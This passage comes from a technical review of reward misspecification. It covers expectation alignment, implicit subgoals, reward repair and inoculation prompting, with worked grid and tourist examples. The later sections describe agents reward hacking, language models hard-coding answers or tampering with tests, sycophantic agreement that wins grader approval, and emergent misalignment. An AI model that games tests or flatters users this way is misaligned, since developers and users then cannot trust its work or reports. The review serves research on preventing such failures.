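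Even the corrected condition, "more than 0", requires only some chance of reaching the target. Alice probably wants Rob to reach it almost every time, but the program would accept a policy that nearly always stays at the gate. The final program also ignores her reward, so Rob may pick a slow policy if several are acceptable.

### What Rob has to know about Alice

The algorithm guarantees a policy that meets Alice's expectations only if Rob has the right human model. Suppose he wrongly thinks she knows that the bridge is weak. His human model then matches the robot model, and the optimal route in both goes through the flowers. Rob concludes that the flowers cannot be forbidden and drives through them without asking.

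This happens whenever Rob thinks the two models are the same, because an optimal policy then meets all the conditions he has inferred. The algorithm therefore can't detect the mistake when a designer understands the task but miscalculates what her reward will do. Given the Hungry Thirsty reward that made endless drinking the best strategy, a robot using this algorithm would conclude, without asking, that the expert wanted it to drink endlessly. The general framework allows for the designer being wrong about how a robot will plan, but the algorithm assumes that she isn't.

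How Rob represents the map determines whether the algorithm would protect him from lava. If the states record only his position, and Alice's expected route crosses squares that turn out to be lava, he will infer that those squares are allowed. If the states also record the terrain, "on lava" is a state Alice never expected him to enter. He will treat it as possibly forbidden and ask before driving onto lava, without needing a prior over rewards.

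Sreedharan and Mechergui suggest an extension for designers who don't plan perfectly. Alice might expect any policy that she would choose with at least a certain probability under the noisy-rational model. A state is then possibly forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and possibly required if at least one visits it. If Alice might have expected either the bridge or the flowers, each is both possibly forbidden and possibly required, so Rob has to ask about them whatever he plans to do. Allowing for human error makes the method safer, but Rob has to ask more questions.

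### Tests on grids

The experiments tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, each in four sizes. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states. In every case, the human's model of the task differed slightly from the robot's. In the walkway task, for example, the human didn't know that the robot could use a movable walkway, and in the maze the human could be wrong about which paths were open.

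The table gives the range of averages across the four sizes of each grid. The last column is for a simplified version of inverse reward design.

| Task | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations broken by the simplified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 2.2 to 14.25 | 8 to 139 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 2.4 to 11.75 | 10 to 135 | 1.4 to 6 |
| Four rooms | 1.4 to 4.44 | 3 to 225 | 1 to 1.42 |
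| Puddle | 2.44 to 5 | 13 to 133 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Maze | 1.66 to 7.5 | 6 to 35 | 1 to 1.46 |

The robot asked about only a small share of the states. It asked the most questions, 14.25 on average, in a walkway grid with 121 squares. In every task except the maze, computing time grew faster than the number of squares. In the four-rooms task, the largest grid had about six times as many squares as the smallest but took over 70 times as long to compute.

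The paper reports averages over five random maps of each size, but 12 of the 20 averages for the number of questions can't come from five maps, because the average of five whole numbers must end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. The number of maps must have varied, and if the researchers left out maps that the algorithm failed to solve, the averages could be too favourable.

They also tried minimax-regret querying, an earlier method that asks the user which side effects are acceptable. It solved none of the tasks within 30 minutes, because the number of policies it had to calculate grew exponentially. They had set the status of every feature to unknown, so it had many features to ask about.

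The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative. The researchers gave the robot a single reward instead of calculating a posterior. This reward assigned a high value to every state that might be required and a negative value to every state that might be forbidden. The robot then maximised it without asking questions or planning for the worst case.

In the bridge example, Rob would never leave the gate under this reward, a failure unrelated to inverse reward design. The gate is on the possibly required list because every policy starts there, so he would earn the high value at every step by staying. Any route to the target would take him through the flowers or along the road, where he would earn less. By contrast, a cautious robot using inverse reward design with the human model would take the road.

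Theorem 1 cannot explain the broken expectations either. Each task had one goal and a set of forbidden states, so a suitable reward existed in every task where the robot could meet the expectations. A fairer test would compare the algorithm with active inverse reward design, which can also ask questions, and would give both methods the human model.

The algorithm broke no expectations in these tests, but that was bound to happen because the researchers gave it the correct human model and used a program that knew the expectation set to answer its questions. They did no user study, so the results measure how many questions the robot needed to ask but not how reliably people would answer them.

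### Goal alignment

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) had already studied a simpler problem, in which the person gives the robot a goal instead of a reward. In their example, a person asks a household robot for a cup of tea. She wants good tea leaves but doesn't say so. The quickest plan uses some poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard, so the robot could do exactly what she asked and still disappoint her.

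She also gives the robot a plan: fetch the ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders, but her plan is still evidence of what she wants. The robot simulates the plan in the human model, where climbing works, and assumes that everything she wants is true in the final state. In that state, the tea contains good leaves, but the ladder is also next to the cupboard, so the robot has to work out which of these facts she cares about.

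If the robot can make all of these facts true in some other way, it does so without asking any questions. If it can't, it estimates how likely each fact is to be part of her goal:

P(fact is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |length of her plan − length of the shortest plan that includes the fact|)

Both lengths count actions in the human model. Suppose her plan has seven actions, while the shortest plan for making tea has three. If including good leaves raises the shortest plan to seven actions, wanting them would explain her long plan, and the fact gets a weight of 1. If including a clean spoon leaves the shortest plan at three actions, wanting one would not explain her long plan, and at β = 1 the fact gets a weight of only 0.02.

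Wanting the ladder next to the cupboard would also explain a longer plan, so the robot has to ask. It starts with the questions that seem most likely to settle whether it can achieve her goal. For instance, if it can't use the ladder and she says that it must, it can stop asking. Otherwise, it stops once it has a plan that achieves everything she might still want, or once it knows that no such plan exists. In the tea example, it asked an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs.

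Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that the robot should ask about specific facts, not just "Is that all you want?" The person left out the good leaves because of what she believed about the task, and a general question wouldn't change those beliefs.

The method was tested on 25 standard planning problems. The robot received each goal with one randomly chosen condition removed. The simulated person's model of the task omitted some of the requirements and side effects of actions, so the person thought the task was easier than it was.

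In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot asked nothing because it could reproduce the whole final state the person expected. In the other 12, it asked about roughly three-quarters of the facts on average, and in one it asked 29 questions. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from checking whether the robot could reproduce the final state, which doesn't depend on the probability formula. The method worked least well in problems about stacking blocks, where the final states contained few facts and the robot asked about nearly all of them.

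The master's thesis *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui, 2024) presents the method in more detail and also evaluates it on standard planning problems. As with expectation alignment, the robot in these tests had access to the human model and got correct answers to all its questions. A real person who had never considered that the robot might be unable to climb a ladder might struggle to say whether she needed the ladder or just the tea leaves.

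## Implicit subgoals: what people leave unsaid because it seems unavoidable

A tourist asks an assistant for a route to an art museum. She wants to cross the river and see the city centre, but she mentions neither because she thinks every route includes both. The assistant knows about roadworks and a metro that she doesn't know about, and it plans a trip that avoids the river and the centre. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a method for finding wishes that people leave unsaid because they seem unavoidable.

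This method needs only a set of models that includes the human model, whereas the algorithm for expectation alignment needs the exact human model. However, this method looks for just one kind of unstated wish.

### Bottleneck states and implicit subgoals

In a given model, a bottleneck state is one that every route from the start to the goal passes through. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck state in the human model that the person wants the robot to visit on the way to the goal.

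Suppose the tourist believes that she must cross the bridge from her hotel, walk through the centre, and then go through the park or along the high street to the museum. The bridge and the centre are bottlenecks in her model, but the park and the high street are not. She has no reason to ask for a route over the bridge, because she thinks every route crosses it. If she wanted to see the park, she would have a reason to say so, since the assistant might choose the high street.

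The assistant's model contains different routes:

| Route | Crosses the bridge | Passes through the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Metro all the way | No | No |
| Walk over the bridge, then take the metro | Yes | No |
| Metro to the centre, then walk | No | Yes |

Neither landmark is a bottleneck here, and no route includes both. The assistant has to find out which one, if either, the tourist cares about.

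### Finding the candidates

The assistant starts with a set of models the tourist might have, which differ only in their transition probabilities. It collects the bottlenecks of every model in the set as candidate subgoals.

The set can be infinite, because a probability can take infinitely many values. Tulli and colleagues avoid this problem with determinisation, which turns each possible result of an action into a separate action that always has that result. If the tourist thinks a bus usually takes the bridge but sometimes takes a tunnel, the determinised model has one action for the bridge and another for the tunnel.

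Determinisation preserves bottlenecks because it keeps the same possible routes and discards only their probabilities. It also leaves finitely many models, since a finite set of states and actions allows only finitely many combinations of possible moves. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that people may themselves ignore probabilities and reason with a determinised model, which would still have the same bottlenecks.

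To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the assistant penalises it, gives the goal a reward smaller in size than the penalty, and plans in the determinised model. If the best plan has positive value, some route avoids the state, so it is not a bottleneck. Suppose the penalty is −2, the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. In the tourist's model, the bridge is one step from the hotel and the museum is four steps from it.

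Testing the bridge is worth (0.9 × −2) + (0.9⁴ × 1) = −1.14, so the best plan is to stay at the hotel, which is worth 0.

Testing the park: the high street route is worth 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.66.

The test therefore identifies the bridge as a bottleneck but not the park.

Tulli and colleagues call access to a set of models a weak assumption, because the set could contain every possible model. But if the assistant included every model, it would learn nothing from the bottlenecks. For any state, there is a model in which the only route to the goal passes through it, so every state would be a candidate. A finite set can also be enormous. A grid of 16 squares has 256 possible moves from one square to another or back to itself, and about 10⁷⁷ combinations of those moves.

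The method therefore needs a reasonably good guess about what the person misunderstands. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) offers one way to organise such guesses, separating mistakes about objects from mistakes about actions, and general mistakes from mistakes about the current scene. For example, a person might wrongly think that a robot can pour from bottles, or that it has seen a particular flask.

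### Finding what the robot can achieve together

The assistant next looks for the largest sets of candidates that one policy can achieve. A policy achieves a set of subgoals if every route it might take to the goal passes through all of them. The assistant starts with all the candidates. If no policy achieves them all, it removes one at a time and tries again. In the example, it finds two sets, one containing only the bridge and the other only the centre.

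To check a set of subgoals, the assistant adds to each state a record of the subgoals already visited. It rewards reaching the goal only if the record is complete, finds the best policy, and checks that this policy can never reach the goal with a subgoal missing.

The published version of this check can fail when actions have random results. Suppose one bus always reaches the museum but bypasses the centre 10% of the time, while another always goes through the centre but breaks down on half its trips. The first bus earns the reward 90% of the time and the second only 50%, so the planner picks the first. That policy fails the check, and the assistant wrongly concludes that it cannot guarantee a visit to the centre. The 2025 version also penalises reaching the goal without completing every subgoal. If the penalty is large enough, the planner picks the second bus and the check gives the right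 answer.

### Which question to ask first

The assistant can ask the tourist whether a particular state is one of her subgoals. It wants to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either has a policy that achieves all her subgoals or knows that none exists. Let B be the candidates it hasn't asked about and K the subgoals she has confirmed. The expected cost of asking about state s is:

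Q((B, K), s) = C(s) + P(s is a subgoal) × V(B without s, K with s) + P(s is not a subgoal) × V(B without s, K)

C(s) is the cost of the question, and V is the lowest expected cost of the questions that remain. V is 0 in two cases. If no policy achieves everything in K, the assistant knows it can't satisfy her. If one policy achieves everything in both B and K, the assistant can visit all the remaining candidates whether she wants them or not. Otherwise, V is the lowest value of Q over the candidates in B.

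Suppose each question carries a penalty of 1, and the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the tourist wants to cross the bridge and, independently, a 50% chance that she wants to see the centre.

Bridge first: 1 + (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0) = 1.1

Centre first: 1 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5

The assistant should ask about the bridge. If she says no, it can take her through the centre without asking whether she wants to see it. If she says yes, it has to ask about the centre too, because it can't include both. In general, when two candidates conflict, it should ask first about the one she is less likely to want.

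A robot that chose questions by information gain would ask about the centre, because that answer would give it 1 bit, while the answer about the bridge would give it only 0.47. It would learn more from its first question but would need more questions on average to choose a route.

Tulli and colleagues solve the general problem as another MDP, in which each state records the answers so far and each action is a question. The 2025 version treats yes and no as equally likely, so both orders in the example would take 1.5 questions on average. A reward for shorter routes can then break the tie, but it is too small to justify an extra question.

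### Landmarks the robot cannot reach

Now suppose the tourist also believes that every route passes through an old gate, which is closed to visitors. Tulli and colleagues prove that the assistant can ask about such unreachable bottlenecks first without increasing the expected number of questions. This makes the calculation much smaller. Each candidate is confirmed, ruled out or still unknown, so 12 candidates have 531,441 combinations. If four are unreachable, the assistant can ask about those first and plan for only the 6,561 combinations of the other eight.

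If the tourist is 50% likely to want each landmark, the expected numbers of questions are:

Gate first: 1 + (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 1.5) = 1.75

Bridge first: 1 + (0.5 × 1.5) + (0.5 × 1) = 2.25

If she says yes about the gate, no route can satisfy her, so the assistant can stop asking questions. Starting with the bridge is worse because even if she says no, the assistant still has to ask about the gate.

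But the result depends on the even odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she wants to see the gate and a 90% chance for each of the other two.

Gate first: 1 + (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 1.9) = 2.71

Bridge first: 1 + (0.9 × 1.1) + (0.1 × 1) = 2.09

She very probably wants both the bridge and the centre, which is impossible, and two questions will usually confirm this. The assistant then doesn't need to ask about the gate. So a robot with good information about what people tend to want shouldn't always start by asking about the unreachable states.

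Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, had already studied a closely related problem in which the user is more likely to allow some side effects than others. Their robot asks which side effects the user would accept until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. In one example, it can reach a switch by two paths. Both paths disturb one shared object, and each also disturbs an object that the other doesn't. There is a 50% chance that the user will allow the robot to disturb the shared object, and a 60% chance for each of the other two. Asking about the shared object first takes 1.7 questions on average, while asking first about the objects the user is more likely to allow takes 2.24.

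Finding the exact best order of questions is intractable when there are many objects, so Zhang and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot finds small sets of objects such that a safe path exists once the user has allowed at least one object from every set. In the example, one set contains the shared object and the other contains the remaining two. The algorithm uses these sets to choose one question at a time. It found nearly optimal questions with much less computation than the exact method. A similar shortcut might help with implicit subgoals.

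### Tests on grids

Tulli and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of grid. The maze has random obstacles, and the four-rooms grid has rooms joined by doorways. The puddle grid adds puddles that carry a penalty, and the rocks grid adds valuable and dangerous rocks. In the main tests, the robot considered 20 possible human models and obstacles covered 10% of the grid. The baseline robot asked about every bottleneck.

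| Grid | 4×4: method / baseline | 6×6: method / baseline | 8×8: method / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 / 3.9 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Four rooms | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| Puddle | 3.3 / 4.8 | 4.3 / 7.7 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Rocks | 2.5 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 6.9 | 3.2 / 11.6 |

The method asked fewer questions than the baseline in every case except the largest four-rooms grid. On the other 8×8 grids, it asked about 72% fewer. The baseline is weak, though, because it keeps asking even after the answers have determined what to do. Comparing the method with a robot that asked in random order but stopped at that point would show how much the choice of question matters.

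The statistics are also unclear. The paper cites p-values to support the lower question counts, but the same values appear on its chart of running times. It also reports a reduction of 0% for the smallest four-rooms grid, even though the question count there fell from 3.7 to 2.0.

The maze, puddle and rocks grids gave the same averages at 8×8. Puddles and rocks change the reward but not where the robot can go, and bottlenecks depend only on where it can go. The three domains may therefore be little more than one test.

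Asking the questions took 2 to 3 seconds on the smaller grids. On the 8×8 grids, the pruning step took 308 to 325 seconds and made the method at most 5% faster. With ten human models, increasing the share of the grid covered by obstacles from 10% to 15% raised the total time from 4.1–9.2 seconds to 13.1–50.7 seconds.

### How people responded

The published version adds a study of 54 people recruited online. In one scenario, they wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, and they believed they would have to pass the port because they needed a ferry. In the other, they asked for coffee and expected dark roast beans, because they believed the robot couldn't reach the fridge or pantry where the light roast was. One robot asked about every location or action, which took 22 questions for the museum and five for the coffee. The other asked a single question about a critical bottleneck.

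Of the 54 participants, 37 said they would buy the robot that asked one question (68.5%, p = 0.009). The preference was significant for the museum but not for the coffee, where the longer list of questions was much shorter than the museum's. The study shows that people dislike long lists of questions, but it didn't test whether the algorithm can find the right question when it has to guess what someone believes.

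It also raises doubts about the method's assumption that the person always answers correctly. Participants chose the response that matched the best way to do the task only 68.1% of the time, and nearly everyone got the questions about loading coffee beans wrong. Tulli and colleagues take this to confirm that people's assumptions differ from the robot's. It may also mean that people struggle to answer questions about a task they misunderstand. If each answer were independently right 68.1% of the time, a robot that asked three questions would get three correct answers only 32% of the time.

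### What the method misses

Computation grows exponentially with the number of subgoals, because each added subgoal doubles the number of states needed to record which ones have been visited. An 8×8 grid has 64 states with no subgoals, 65,536 with ten, and about 67 million with 20. The search for achievable sets may also have to check a large share of all possible combinations of subgoals.

Assuming that people can recognise a subgoal when asked is weaker than assuming that they can list all their goals in advance, which they often can't. But the weaker assumption still depends on how the robot describes its states. If one state covers both the city centre and the metro station beneath it, the assistant may count an underground trip as a visit to the centre. The tourist could correctly say that she wants to see the centre and still travel underground the whole way.

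A bigger gap is that the method misses unstated wishes that aren't bottlenecks. If the tourist thinks the bus crosses the bridge 99% of the time and takes a tunnel otherwise, the bridge isn't a bottleneck in her model. She might still not mention that she wants to cross it, because people rarely bother to rule out a 1% chance. The assistant would never ask about the bridge, since the method ignores how likely each route is.

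Expectation alignment covers more of these cases because it considers every state that all optimal policies visit, even if worse policies avoid it. If the tourist assumed that the assistant would take the quickest route and that this route went through the park, the park would be a candidate subgoal.

### Asking language models to find unstated goals

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models can find goals that a person left out. They gave each model a robot's view of a planning problem, a person's mistaken view of it, and the person's plan, and asked it to name every goal, including any the person had not stated. None of the four models asked a question unprompted, though the prompt did ask directly for the goals.

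The researchers then told three of the models to ask questions, which another language model answered in place of the person. Gemma went from finding exactly the right hidden goals in 18% of block-stacking problems to 55% under one pair of otherwise identical prompts. Qwen, the strongest model overall, fell from 56% to 52% on the same measure for problems about planetary rovers. It also added goals the person didn't have in 36% of cases on average when it had the answers, up from 11%.

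These results are hard to interpret because the model that answered often listed the goals outright and sometimes gave false information. The task also differs from the tourist's, since the person's plan reveals much more than a destination does. Still, a language model that has both views of a task doesn't reliably work out what the difference between them implies.

People also leave requirements unstated for reasons other than a mistaken view of the task. For *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 scenarios in which an agent could discover unstated requirements by exploring. A request to delete old documents, for example, implicitly excludes active projects and files with no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. The benchmark includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed,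 so the score is weak evidence of how often agents fail at ordinary requests.

A robot can sometimes correct the belief behind the misunderstanding instead of working out the person's goals. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a robot that watches for false beliefs and intervenes only when one prevents someone from completing a task. When a man looks for an apple in the wrong place, the robot fetches it from the fridge. The tourist's false belief wouldn't trigger this help, because it only makes her miss the city centre and doesn't stop her from reaching the museum.

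Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help either. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, agents that asked the shopper questions early usually finished the task, but they did no better on the implicit requirements than agents that searched more thoroughly. Average accuracy across seven models fell from 51.8% on tasks with at most one implicit requirement to 27.2% on tasks with three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect.

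## Correcting written rewards with feedback, in control tasks and language models

Asking about unstated wishes works only if someone can guess what to ask. Another approach is to let the robot act on the written reward in a simulator, see what goes wrong and correct the reward. Most designers already do this by hand. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automate it in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method, preference-based reward repair, learns a correction to the written reward from a person's comparisons of pairs of trajectories.

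### Adding a correction to the proxy

The corrected reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g is a neural network that is zero in the first round. Using a correction doesn't rule out any true reward, since g can correct whatever the proxy got wrong. The method saves effort if g is simpler than the whole reward. This is plausible because a proxy that leads to terrible behaviour may be wrong about only a few steps.

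The method also needs a reference policy, such as an older controller or a policy that imitates a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward.
2. Collect k trajectories from that policy and k from the reference policy.
3. Pair each trajectory from one policy with each from the other, and ask a person which she prefers in each of the k² pairs.
4. Fit g again to all the answers so far.

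The method assumes that her answers follow the noisy-rational model with β = 1. For two trajectories, this becomes:

P(she prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(ξ₂) − r(ξ₁)))

Suppose Rob is back on the first lava map, where Alice's proxy gives the straight route 7 points and the detour 2. He takes the straight route through the lava, while the reference policy takes the detour. Alice prefers the detour, an answer to which her own proxy gives a probability of only 0.7%. The correction could explain her answer by raising the reward of the detour or by lowering that of the straight route. To choose between them, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues pick the g that minimises the sum of three terms:

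- the preference loss, which is the sum of −log P over her answers
- λ₁ times the average of g(ξ₁)² + g(ξ₂)² over pairs that the proxy ranked correctly
- λ₂ times the average of g(ξ)² over the preferred trajectories in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly

Here g(ξ) is the total correction along a trajectory. (The paper's formula for the preference loss omits the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would make her answers as unlikely as possible.) The λ₁ term discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The λ₂ term discourages raising the reward of trajectories she likes, so the method mostly lowers the reward of those she rejects.

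If g depends only on terrain, a penalty on dirt would also change the detour's reward, so most of the correction falls on lava. A correction of −3 per lava square lowers the straight route's reward to −2 and raises the probability of Alice's answer to 98%.

This approach suits proxies that are too generous, and the researchers say most known examples of reward hacking involve such proxies. They also shrink λ₁ and λ₂ as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so that the method can learn other corrections when the proxy is too harsh.

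### What the guarantees cover

If a proxy overrates one bad route and ranks the best route second, a single comparison between Rob's current route and a reference route may be enough to fix it. With n routes, comparing random pairs would take n/2 comparisons on average to reveal the same mistake.

But the method can also stop too early. Suppose that after the lava correction, Rob takes a route across a meadow, although Alice would prefer a dirt path. She prefers the meadow to the reference route, just as the proxy predicted, so the correction doesn't change and Rob never offers her the path.

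The full algorithm guards against this. It keeps a list of policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far, and finds the two whose expected features differ most in ways that earlier comparisons haven't settled. It compares the usual pair if that pair is nearly as informative, to within a factor C₁, and otherwise compares these two.

With this safeguard, total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The proof assumes that the true reward of a trajectory is linear in known features and that answers follow the noisy-rational model.

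This bound does not cover the version used in the experiments. Finding the most informative pair is intractable in complex tasks, so the researchers set C₁ to 0, which turns the safeguard off. For that version, they prove a weaker guarantee that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy. Even this proof assumes error-free answers based on how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour, whereas the simulated answers in the experiments were noisy and based on total reward.

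### Results on four benchmarks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks whose proxies are known to cause reward hacking.

| Task | What the proxy leads to | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | The agent stays at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
| Traffic control | Autonomous cars block a slip road to keep average speed high | Imitates a model of human driving | 361 |
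| Insulin dosing | The policy cuts costs at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few demonstrations by a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Pandemic rules | Lockdowns stay strict even when infections are low | Imitates real governments' strategies | 6,241 |

After two rounds, reward repair did substantially better than every rival method on three of the tasks, and on traffic control it matched a method that learns a reward from scratch. The two rounds took 722 comparisons for tomatoes and traffic, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. Over nine runs, no rival did significantly better than reward repair in any round after the comparisons began.

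The tomato task shows why learning from scratch can take longer. After about 1,800 comparisons, the rival method had learnt that trajectories with more visits to tomatoes are better, so it rewarded the agent for being on a tomato square. The agent then stayed on one tomato square, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each.

Starting from the proxy was not enough. An earlier method, residual reward modelling, also adds a learned correction to the proxy, but it compares only trajectories from its current policy. In the tomato task, these all headed for the sprinkler and differed mainly in how many tomatoes they passed on the way. The method therefore raised the reward of that part of the grid, so the agent never explored the rest. Reward repair also did worse without the λ₁ and λ₂ terms, because it raised the reward of whatever the reference policy did, so the agent copied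 that policy's mistakes.

The reference policy can be poor, and replacing it with a random one made little difference. Replacing the proxy reward with an untrained neural network mattered more, since the agent then did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task.

The researchers simulated all the answers to these comparisons from the true reward because collecting so many from experts would have been prohibitively expensive. Their method needs fewer comparisons than its rivals, but 12,482 is still far more than a designer is likely to make. A designer might reduce the effort by ranking or scoring the 158 trajectories in each round of the pandemic task instead of comparing 6,241 pairs. Mistakes would also matter, since performance in the tomato task fell when the simulated person's accuracy on certain pairs dropped from 90% to 75%.

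### Observing failures and inferring them

Reward repair and inverse reward design both treat the proxy as fallible, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that it works well in the training environment and may fail elsewhere. In the four benchmarks, the proxy fails in the training environment itself. A robot using inverse reward design would take the blocked slip road as evidence that the designer wanted it blocked, whereas with reward repair the designer sees the blocked road and can reject it.

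On the other hand, Rob has to drive through lava, at least in a simulator, before Alice can object. Inverse reward design with worst-case planning can keep him away from lava that neither of them has seen.

A repaired reward is also a single best guess that doesn't record what remains uncertain. Alice's answer is almost as likely with a lava weight of −3 as with −100. If Rob keeps the −3 and moves to a map where crossing one lava square saves ten squares of dirt, he will cross it. The benchmarks don't test this kind of move, because the agents stay in the simulator where the reward was repaired. Even there, the policy trained on the repaired insulin reward eventually got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, although longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

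*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses uncertainty by shrinking rewards where value estimates or human raters disagree. Its grid tests are weak evidence for the method because one simulated rater gives erratic scores at exactly the trap squares.

### Test suites and graders as proxies

Developers also train language models on written signals. For coding tasks, the signal is often whether a program passes a set of tests. For other tasks, it may be a score from a grader, either a person or another model. Both signals are proxies for what the developer wants.

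Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and rewards the model if the function gives the right answer for 2024. She later also checks 2023 and 1900, neither of which was a leap year.

| Program | 2024 (rewarded test) | 2023 (hidden test) | 1900 (hidden test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Checks whether the year divides by 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
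| Applies the full calendar rule | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All three programs earn the same reward, although only the last does the task. The single test doesn't include the cases where the programs differ, just as Alice's map didn't include lava. Adding tests for the other two years would fix this example, but a model might still find a loophole, such as tampering with the tests. Graders have similar gaps. If they tend to approve of answers that agree with the user, a model can earn a high score by agreeing with users who are wrong.

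### Changing the instruction instead of the reward

If better tests are too expensive, a developer can change the training instructions instead. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then remove it when they use the model. For example, they tell the model that its code should work only on the test it can see.

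In their coding experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on solutions that hard-code the answer to one visible test. They then gave it new problems and checked its programs against the visible test and two hidden ones. The model learnt to hard-code without the added instruction, but hard-coded less and solved more problems correctly with it. Two of the four instructions made the model better than before training, even though every training example was a hack. When half the examples were correct solutions, all four did. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, were much less effective.

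Wichers and colleagues found similar effects in three other settings. In one, a model learnt to score restaurant reviews from data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance were always positive. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy lost to this false pattern. In another, a model learnt to agree with users because the users in its training data were always right about a maths problem. Telling it to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced this habit, but the instruction was much less effective with "respond" in place of "behave". In the third, most of the instructions they tried reduced harassment in a model trained on toxic Reddit replies.

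Asking for bad behaviour can make a model behave better because the bad behaviour is then weaker evidence that the model would behave badly without being asked. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be one that always hard-codes answers or one that follows instructions, and then we see it hard-code an answer. If the prompt asked for a general solution, and a model that follows instructions would hard-code only 5% of the time, we should now be 95% sure that the model always hard-codes. If the prompt asked for hard-coding, both kinds of model would do it, so we should stay at 50%. Rob learnt nothing from Alice's lava weight of 0 for the same reason.

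Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. In one test, they trained a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, and it then answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish training examples, the model reliably answered in French without the instruction.

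They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause it, one of which contained examples of reward hacking. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the general misbehaviour in all three cases. However, the models still showed the narrow behaviour when the instruction was removed. For instance, a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

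### From fixed examples to reinforcement learning

Both papers trained models to imitate fixed examples, which stand in for the behaviour a flawed reward would encourage. Neither used reinforcement learning, where a model finds the flaws itself, but some evidence suggests the technique still works there. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 2025 study of Anthropic's production training, in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. This figure measures how much less the misbehaviour spread, not whether the model hacked less.

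These results support the idea behind inverse reward design that what a system learns from a reward depends on the reward's context. But a developer can write an inoculation prompt only if she already knows what the model is likely to do wrong, so Alice could not have written one about lava. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that early experiments suggest the effect may weaken with longer training. The method also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

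*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the unwanted behaviour can also return under unrelated prompts, and that inoculation can hinder learning of the desired behaviour. It proposes using a small set of clean examples from a range of contexts to show the model that it should keep the desired behaviour without the unwanted behaviour. This method substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the desired behaviour than ordinary inoculation did.

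### Inverse reward design for language models

No work found so far applies inverse reward design to language models. The similarly named "reverse reward engineering" in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) works in the opposite direction. It treats a given reward signal as the truth and searches for a simple written reward, based on features such as answer length, that raises this signal when a model trains on it.

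Applying inverse reward design directly to a language model would probably take a lot of computation. For the leap-year task, the model would need information about which years the developer had in mind and which other tests she could have written. It would then have to compute what behaviour each alternative set of tests would have produced. Rob can do this by planning a route on a small grid, but a language model could require a separate training run for every set of tests.
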